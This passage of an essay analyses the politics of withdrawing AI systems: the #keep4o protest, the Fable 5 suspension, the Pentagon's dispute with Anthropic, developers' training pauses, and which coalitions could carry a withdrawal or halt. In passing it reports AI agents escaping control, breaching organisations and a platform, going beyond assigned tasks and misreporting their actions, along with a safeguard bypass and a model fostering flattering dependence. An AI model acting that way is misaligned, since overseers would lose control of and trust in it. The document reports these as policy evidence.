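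Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights or consent (27.7% against 14.9%), but no more likely, within the margin of error, to mention friendship or loss. Grief alone therefore does not explain why these users claimed a right. Among the 31 posts that used the strongest words, such as "forced", about half made a claim about rights, though Lai treats that figure as suggestive because the group is so small. The link between lost choice and claims about rights matters for planning a withdrawal, because a company can give users notice and a choice of replacements even when it cannot offer them the same model.

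The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. They exclude Reddit, other languages and people who cancelled without posting, so the protest was certainly larger. But the group visibly protesting on X was small, as Oliver and Marwell's idea of a critical mass would predict. The protesters also had advantages that opponents of AI usually lack, because they all lost the model on the same day, knew which company had withdrawn it, and could write a post in a minute. When OpenAI gave in, every paying user regained the model, including free riders who had never complained.

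### Why the larger protest failed

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 15 days. It said it had used the earlier complaints to make newer models warmer and let users adjust the models' tone. Developers who built products on OpenAI's models could keep using GPT-4o for the time being.

The second protest was larger than the first, but OpenAI did not bring the model back. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the retirement on 13 February.

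The most likely explanation is that the protesters had less leverage in February than in August. In August, GPT-4o had been the default until the day it disappeared, and GPT-5 had launched with faults, including a switching system that sent questions to the wrong model. Many unhappy subscribers might have left. By February, OpenAI could accept losing the 0.1% of users who, by its own count, still chose GPT-4o each day.

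That percentage may understate how many people wanted the model. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so a share of all users would include many people who could not have chosen it. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch a sensitive conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. A company that controls the default model, the model menu and the published usage figures can shrink the group that would resist a withdrawal before announcing it.

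Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts by what people were asking for. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and about 1% asked for compensation or another remedy. These percentages are rough because a model did the sorting, and Wu has so far checked only one part of it, using one human reader and a sample of 200 posts. The pattern is still plausible, and it differs from Robodebt, where victims had lost money that a court could order the government to repay.

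GPT-4o's warmth was also part of the case against it. Wu notes that OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Pierson argued that welfare programmes create their own defenders over decades, but a chatbot may do so within months. The users it harms by making them dependent may be among its strongest defenders.

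*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also tested the users' complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy, and concluded that something else had changed. If so, part of what people missed may have been familiarity, which a replacement cannot offer at first. This would fit the experiments on status quo bias.

### Fable 5

The US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the government issued an export control order, a legal tool for keeping sensitive technology from foreigners.

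According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's account needs independent support because the company had the most to lose from the order. The account was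 hard to check at the time because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

The customers with the largest professional stake organised over a single weekend. On Monday 15 June, Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) reported that more than 50 security leaders had asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they said hampered defence against cyberattacks. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gave a higher count and reported some dissent. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer criticised signatories for playing down a danger they had previously stressed. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos 5 anyway.

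The government restored a group of US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing, quicker warnings about misuse, and computing power for research. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

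The security leaders' letter may have helped, but the government also got a technical fix and several promises before it relented. The case is therefore poor evidence that organised users can force a government to restore a dangerous model. If attackers could have used weaker models instead, as Anthropic argued, the suspension protected almost nobody. Even if the government was right about the danger, the new classifier removed at least some of the reason to continue the suspension.

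The government needed no new law or public campaign to suspend Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the same officials could lift the order just as easily. The suspension lasted 18 days, too short for anyone to build a business or career that depended on the model's absence. Patashnik's account of lasting reforms suggests that a withdrawal will be fragile without people who have a stake in keeping it.

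The government handled another new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, more quietly. It asked the company to limit the release to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Customers who never had a model have less reason to sign a letter demanding access than customers who lost one.

### The order against Claude in government

The dispute over the US government's own use of Claude lasted much longer, and it began because officials thought the model was too restricted. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

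On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch to another product. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that two lawsuits were already under way and the government had still not issued instructions to carry out the President's post across all agencies.

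Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had based the label on two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 27 August, the day Hegseth's six months ran out, she ruled that the label under the first law was "illegal and baseless". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond.

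Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The vote was 2–1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change Claude to stop it performing military tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other agencies remain free to use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

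The reported costs are mostly Anthropic's. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports the company's warning that the label could cost it billions in lost business and reputational damage. These figures leave out what agencies and contractors spent on replacing Claude, which would be more useful for judging how hard it is to remove a model from an institution that relies on it. Seven months after the order, the court described the removal as continuing, which suggests that six months was not enough, though the litigation may also have slowed it.

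The government itself had trouble doing without the company. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the order, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Officials later kept discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company they had labelled a risk. Lin treated this as evidence that they did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a government may struggle to give up the most capable model even after denouncing its maker.

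This was the withdrawal of one supplier, and the government's use of AI would not have fallen if a rival had taken over the work. The case is therefore weak evidence of how suppliers would respond to a ban on a class of uses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but objected to the sweeping penalties. If the Pentagon had let the contract expire, it would probably have avoided most of this litigation.

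### Stopping a model before release

Developers have paused some of their own work without a coalition. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

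Both companies' models had already caused serious incidents. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Claude models had breached three organisations during faulty tests. The victims were identifiable but did not need to campaign, because each company could see that its models had escaped its control, and each risked losing customers and inviting regulation if that happened again.

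OpenAI paused again in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent in training, which should have been offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. By 25 September it had also paused the training and testing of its most powerful models, and their use with outside tools, until it had better safeguards. It did not say when that would be.

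Three days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two internal safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said that there was a trade-off in safety and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions.

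OpenAI gave up some revenue and perhaps some ground to its rivals, but no customer had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra or grown attached to its personality. Its customers also had other new models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Loss-aversion experiments measure gains and losses from a reference point, which here is what people already had, so the people who wanted GPT-6.1 missed a gain rather than suffering a loss as GPT-4o's users did.

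GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, also raised safety concerns, but it stayed on sale while OpenAI shelved its unreleased successor. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity abilities "critical", and the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI put safeguards on the released model and its successor did worse on some tests. Still, it suggests that a model is easiest to withdraw before anyone can use it. Governments and researchers who want to influence that decision would need access to test results before release.

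The shelving may not be permanent. Mint describes OpenAI as working on safety before it releases Astra or later models, and OpenAI did not commit in its announcement to abandoning the model. Almost everything known about the decision, including the reasons for it, comes from OpenAI. The company had a safety motive for delay and also a commercial one, which was to avoid another embarrassing incident.

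### A promise to pause

Months before these pauses, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, and earlier versions promised a pause if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

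The change reflects a collective action problem among developers. Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe. If one stops, it bears the whole cost of stopping and removes at most a fifth of the risk. It removes less if its customers move to the other four, which can then spend the extra revenue on training. A company that expects this has good reason to make its promise depend on what its rivals do, even if all five would prefer that everyone stopped.

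The events of August are consistent with this. Anthropic's pause covered only part of its training and lasted weeks, so rivals had little time to take advantage of it. OpenAI was dealing with its own incidents at the same time, which further reduced Anthropic's disadvantage. The old promise could have required Anthropic to stop for as long as a safety problem remained unsolved, while competitors continued. Both companies' chief executives later called for the whole industry to slow down, which also suggests they think companies must undertake long pauses together.

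The policy change shows the weakness of relying on developers' own decisions. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to pause or to drop its promise. The people who might have benefited from a longer pause had no vote on the policy and no contract to enforce. A law could give them a vote or an enforceable right, but it would have to pass the legislatures where organised opponents have most influence.

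### Easy replacements and short absences

In each of these cases, the people who lost a model could use another. ChatGPT users had GPT-5 and its successors, Fable 5's users had Anthropic's other models, and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors. The GPT-4o protest shows that a replacement may not satisfy everyone, but most people accepted one. Users would have no replacement if a government shut down existing models and halted new ones.

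The longest completed suspension lasted less than three weeks, and the companies' summer pauses lasted only a little longer. Nobody had time to learn how to work without AI, the way voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model learn whether a reform has helped them. Losses may also grow differently over a short absence than over years. A security team can postpone some work for 18 days, but a team that expects never to regain a tool has to hire people or accept more risk.

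Half a dozen cases from three decision-makers are too few to show how often withdrawals succeed, and like the lists of cancelled algorithms, they leave out unannounced decisions. Developers presumably drop many models during testing without telling anyone, so withdrawal before release is probably even more common than these cases suggest.

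## Which coalitions could carry a withdrawal of AI

Developers have shelved unreleased models on their own authority. Removing AI that people already use, or stopping every developer at once, would take a coalition strong enough to defeat the people who would lose from it.

### The public, activists and sympathetic officials

*Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull 2012) compares consumer politics in several countries and disputes Olson's view that scattered interests usually lose. Trumbull argues that, for these interests, getting organised matters less than convincing legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. Activists do this by forming what he calls legitimacy coalitions with regulators, and sometimes with part of the industry, around an argument that ties their demand to the public interest. In his cases, industry had less influence over farm policy in Europe and drug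 policy in the United States than people usually assume.

Regulators can act for a scattered public because, unlike most of its members, they work on the problem every day as part of their job, can order companies to hand over evidence, and may gain standing if they succeed. Activists find and publicise cases, and the public only has to agree when asked.

The best evidence on AI comes from campaigns against data centres. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that local campaigns led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. It advises campaigners to work through local government and to talk about wages, prices and bills, because warnings about extinction often seem remote from people's lives. But these campaigns stopped new construction rather than withdrawing AI already in use, and the Dutch government halted the largest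 projects only while it worked out rules.

This kind of alliance depends on officials who may lose office or lack the power to act. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI. Even these legislators called on the developers to set up a joint framework for pacing their work, and said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

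Companies can also claim to serve the public interest. Some of the coalitions Trumbull describes formed around wider access to goods, and an AI company can argue that its chatbot gives legal or medical advice to people who cannot afford a professional. Public coalitions are therefore best suited to removing a system from an institution or banning a class of uses, where activists can point to people who have been harmed.

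### People who would profit from withdrawal

A government can also create groups that gain a lot from a withdrawal. Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) made this argument about climate change in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy*. A carbon tax imposes concentrated losses on polluters, while its benefits are diffuse. If a government first subsidises wind and solar power, it builds up a group of companies, workers and investors who will profit when it later restricts fossil fuels. Meckling and colleagues found that most of the countries and states that had put a price on carbon had supported renewable energy first. This does not prove that the subsidies made the carbon price possible, since a government that cares about the climate would probably adopt both.

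Unions are the clearest candidates to carry a withdrawal of AI. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. The writers had the selective incentives that Olson described, because the contract protected members' own pay and credits. But the contract limited one use of AI in one industry, and the tools stayed on sale.

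Unlike most campaigners, creators have work they can withhold from AI developers. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain jointly over the use of their work to train AI. A whole profession's work may be worth a great deal to a developer, even though one person's is worth almost nothing. They urge AI safety advocates to support the plan because it would reduce the concentration of power in a few companies. They also argue that bargaining would give developers better data, which would improve their models. Creators who receive licence fees have a reason to want AI development to continue, so bargaining could turn them from opponents of AI into suppliers.

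Insurers have a similar conflict. A hospital that cannot insure a diagnostic system may have to drop it, which gives insurers a power campaigners lack. But an insurer earns premiums only while the system runs, so it would usually rather see the system made safer than withdrawn. A rival supplier would gladly replace a competitor's model, as in the Pentagon's removal of Claude, but would oppose a ban that also covered its own model.

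Very few businesses would profit from a halt to frontier development. The nearest equivalent to the wind and solar companies might be makers of equipment for monitoring AI chips. Barnett wants governments to pay for research on such equipment now, so that inspectors could later tell a prohibited training run from ordinary use of a model. He gives technical reasons, but the spending could also create an industry that would gain from a halt. Auditors are less promising allies, because they would have much less to inspect if training stopped. Coalitions built on profit are therefore most likely to succeed when human workers or simpler products can replace the AI.

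### Splitting the AI industry

Developers might support restrictions that also bind their competitors. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and advance beyond human control. The signatories said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

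The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees calling for coordination did not ask for a pause, and Fortune (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague. The vague wording probably attracted people who would disagree with one another about a halt. Still, these employees are hard to replace and have more influence over developers than most outsiders do.

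On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that others can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

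Evaluators matter most to a coalition, because a company that can check its rivals has less reason to fear that they will cheat. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. But they cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down, because competitors who jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

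Washington did not act on the proposal. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, had judged agreement on federal rules almost unimaginable that year. The accord that technology executives signed with President Trump on 29 September was voluntary. A company's warnings about AI are easy to dismiss while it keeps building AI. By late October, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that the capital had lost patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability.

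Amodei (2026) tried again on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a federal law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only frontier developers, and regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A much more capable model could not help build its successor for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.

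Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company began testing a rule that it wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successor's capabilities.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a memo the same day that called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Brockman had earlier helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

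The split in the industry is limited, because Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would also have more shareholders to answer to if it stopped. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, and many of the buyers were presumably counting on growth. Its delay does not cover smaller research projects, and Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments that it may change.

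Some promises may already have weakened. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says the companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will matter unless someone can act on a bad result.

An industry split is therefore most useful for slowing development and for stopping particular models before release. It could still help supporters of a halt if it led to a law that let regulators block a single dangerous training run. A later government could then use the same power against many runs without building a new agency or winning the argument for that power again.

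### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some alliances combine people who support a rule on principle with people who profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described them in 1983 using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because legal shops were closed. Without the two groups having to meet, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws and the bootleggers gave them money.

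The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers that face strong competition as the bootleggers. Costly rules hurt small companies more than large ones, and legislators rely on the large ones for technical advice. The result may be regulatory capture, in which the rules protect the companies they were meant to restrain. R Street stresses that this can happen without cynicism, since a company may sincerely share the advocates' fears.

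David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the same charge against Amodei's plan. He argued that a large developer can easily absorb fixed compliance costs, while a company that adapts many small models cannot. Limiting the law to frontier developers would address much of that complaint, but a company about to catch up with the leaders would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

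R Street's argument is strongest against rules that let established companies keep selling. A withdrawal also takes away their own product, so they need something else to sell, as DuPont had when it backed limits on CFCs. A company that already had an expensive age-checking system, for example, might benefit from a ban on companion chatbots that did not verify users' ages. Legislators could ask how much the sponsor of any such proposal would lose. This test is useful but imperfect, because a company may accept a small loss if its competitors will lose more.

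R Street's warning is a prediction, since it presents no case in which AI developers have captured a regulator, and R Street prefers private governance. The DuPont case shows that a rule can profit its sponsor and still benefit the public. The greater danger for a withdrawal is that the company that stands to profit writes the details of the rule, then leaves the coalition once it has what it wants. This alliance is therefore best suited to banning a class of uses for which some companies sell a safer alternative.

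### Populists on the left and the right

AI has opponents in both American parties. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that almost every senator opposed a federal ban on state AI rules. Democrats attacked billionaires and rising energy bills. Some of Trump's supporters worried about families, religion and the rights of states. Both sides worried about jobs and about what chatbots do to children and lonely people.

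The two sides have different reasons, and they do not always want to withdraw the same things.

| What might be withdrawn | Main argument on the left | Main argument on the right | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for children | Companies put profit before safety | Harm to family life and faith | Good |
| New data centres | Electricity bills, pollution and corporate tax breaks | Local control and opposition to subsidies | Good, at least locally |
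| Software that replaces officials or cuts benefits | Harm to public workers and poor people | Many welcome a smaller government | Poor |
| Police facial recognition | Surveillance and racial bias | Many want the police to keep it, though some fear surveillance | Poor |
| Development of superintelligence | Companies' power and loss of human control | Loss of human control and religious objections | Good in principle, untested in a vote |

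An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 shows that agreement on superintelligence is possible. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

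Signing a letter is much easier than passing a law. The senators who defended state AI rules only had to vote no, and each could do so for a different reason. To withdraw a system, they would have to agree on one text, including its exceptions and the agency that would enforce it. Democrats and Republicans could easily disagree about whether to trust a federal regulator.

WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that Democrats will control Congress next year and may get help from sceptical Republicans, but that Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and therefore many Republicans. The best opportunity is probably either a ban on a narrow class of uses, such as companion chatbots for children, or local votes on data centres, which the president cannot veto.

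### Giving opponents less to lose

A coalition can also succeed by making a withdrawal less painful. Partly for this reason, Barnett's proposed halt would leave existing models running. Restricting only training is also easier to enforce, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could therefore focus on a small number of very large sites.

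Opposition to a training halt might not stay small. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous training run takes 90,000 chips today, an equivalent run in two years would take 10,000 at the slower rate and 25 at the faster one. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power until it affected universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant companies. Barnett's restrictions on research would slow this, but they would also add researchers to the opponents. A halt would be easiest to pass early, when few people would notice the limit.

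A trial moratorium lets people find out whether they would gain from a withdrawal, which many of the 100 voters in the example did not know. The best evidence that a trial can change minds comes from Stockholm, which charged drivers to enter the city centre from January to July 2006, although most residents opposed the charge. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth, and in a referendum that September a narrow majority voted to keep the charge.

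During Stockholm's congestion-charge trial, residents could see that the streets were emptier. Suspending a welfare algorithm for a trial period might be as informative, because the agency could compare errors and waiting times before and after. A trial halt to frontier AI development would produce no comparable results.

No one has run such a trial either. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, as ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported, but developers carried on. Amodei thinks that pause would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two would be valuable now. A pause with a research plan would let people judge at the end, for example, whether developers had learned to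 detect a model that deceives them.

A sunset clause ends a law or programme unless legislators vote to renew it. If an agency's authority to use AI had such a clause, opponents of the system would only have to block the renewal.

Sunset clauses end fewer programmes than their supporters hope. Since 1977, Texas has scheduled its state agencies for abolition unless the legislature, after a commission's review, votes to keep them. The state has closed dozens of agencies, many of them small, but most have survived. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators new surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

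A deadline can matter a great deal when a scandal comes first. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under a provision that was still temporary. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, members of Congress who might have preferred to avoid the question had to vote on it, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Sunset clauses on government AI would probably work the same way, with most systems renewed routinely, but if one had done visible harm, its critics would have a date to prepare for.

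An expiry date can also end a ban, as it did in California with facial recognition. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it.

Governments can also compensate the losers, as Germany did its nuclear utilities, preferably in advance.

### When other countries carry on

Rivalry between states hardly affects a welfare office that drops its fraud detector. It matters more for a ban on a class of uses, because suppliers can move abroad, and it could defeat a halt to frontier development. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written before the EU adopted its AI Act, argues that most states fear driving innovation elsewhere more than they fear regulating too little. Smaller countries mostly have to follow rules that larger ones make. As a result, those with the most power to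 regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

Large states can impose heavy losses on their own companies. Just Security notes that China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 cut their value by trillions of dollars. A government like China's may find the domestic politics of withdrawal easier than a democracy would, but it still has to consider what its rivals will do.

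An invented example shows why two states might both keep going. A state that continues alone gains an advantage worth 30 points, and the state that stopped loses 30. If both continue, neither gains an advantage. Continuing also creates a risk of catastrophe that harms both states equally. In the first version, each state loses 20 points from this risk if one continues and 30 if both do. In the second, people judge the risk to be worse, and each state loses 35 points if one continues and 50 if both do.

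| What one state does | Its result if the rival stops | Its result if the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk: continue | 30 − 20 = 10 | −30 |
| Lower risk: stop | 0 | −30 − 20 = −50 |
| Higher risk: continue | 30 − 35 = −5 | −50 |
| Higher risk: stop | 0 | −30 − 35 = −65 |

If the risk is lower, each state does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and lose 30 points, even though both would be better off if both stopped. An agreement would hold only if cheating brought a penalty of more than 10 points. If the risk is higher, a state still does worse by stopping alone, but does better by stopping if its rival has stopped. Each then needs only good evidence that the other has stopped. Persuading governments that the danger is serious could therefore turn an agreement that needs heavy penalties into one that mostly needs inspection.

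Inspection would be difficult, because states may not want rivals to see their military data centres. But Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Satellite images, power use and chip purchase records could reveal some hidden sites without a visit. Very few factories make advanced chips, so new chips are easier to track. Barnett also thinks that an agreement could start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies, but that a war between them would rule it out.

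A government could pass a conditional law, under which a halt takes effect only when named rivals adopt equivalent rules and inspectors confirm it. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol on CFCs could come into force only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A conditional law costs developers nothing at first, so it might provoke less opposition at home. It would also show rivals that the offer was real. However, a developer that wanted to prevent a halt would then have a reason to try to get another country to refuse.

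Foreign rivalry strains each coalition differently. A union may fear that a ban will send its members' jobs abroad. Developers in democratic countries may agree to pace themselves, but Amodei says they must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Right-wing populists who dislike technology companies may dislike falling behind China even more, and the industry's super PAC spokesman made that appeal to Weigel. Foreign rivalry affects local coalitions least. A halt would need a coalition that included diplomats and military officials as well as domestic groups that campaign on AI.

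International plans remain modest. Trump's government has agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed. Neither measure commits a country to stop anything.

### Withdrawing AI that does more good than harm

A coalition strong enough to remove dangerous AI could also remove useful AI. Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans, and each year the software finds 50 cancers that doctors would have missed but misses ten that doctors would have caught. The families of those ten patients can sue and speak to the press. The 50 patients whose cancers the software found may never learn that doctors would have missed them. Radiologists who fear for their jobs could join the families, and lawyers and journalists would have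 good reasons to help. Even if everyone in the coalition were sincere, withdrawing the software would mean 40 fewer early diagnoses a year.

Ball raises this possibility about the professions. Trumbull's argument that a group with little money can win with a persuasive account of harm makes the possibility more worrying. A campaign against data centres would not distinguish computing power for medical research from computing power for dangerous models.

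A mistaken halt could do much more harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If more advanced AI would prevent five million deaths a year, a halt that delayed it by one year would lose five million lives. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the halt would on average save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. People who think it would cut the chance by a full point will find the halt obviously right, while people who think it would cut it by a thousandth of a point will find it terrible. Nobody can measure the reduction, so a coalition could win this argument with a wrong estimate.

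Legislators could guard against the smaller mistakes by requiring a comparison between the system and whatever would replace it, using cases from before the software arrived. The record would then include both the hospital's 50 extra diagnoses and the ten failures. This comparison is not possible for models that developers have not yet trained.
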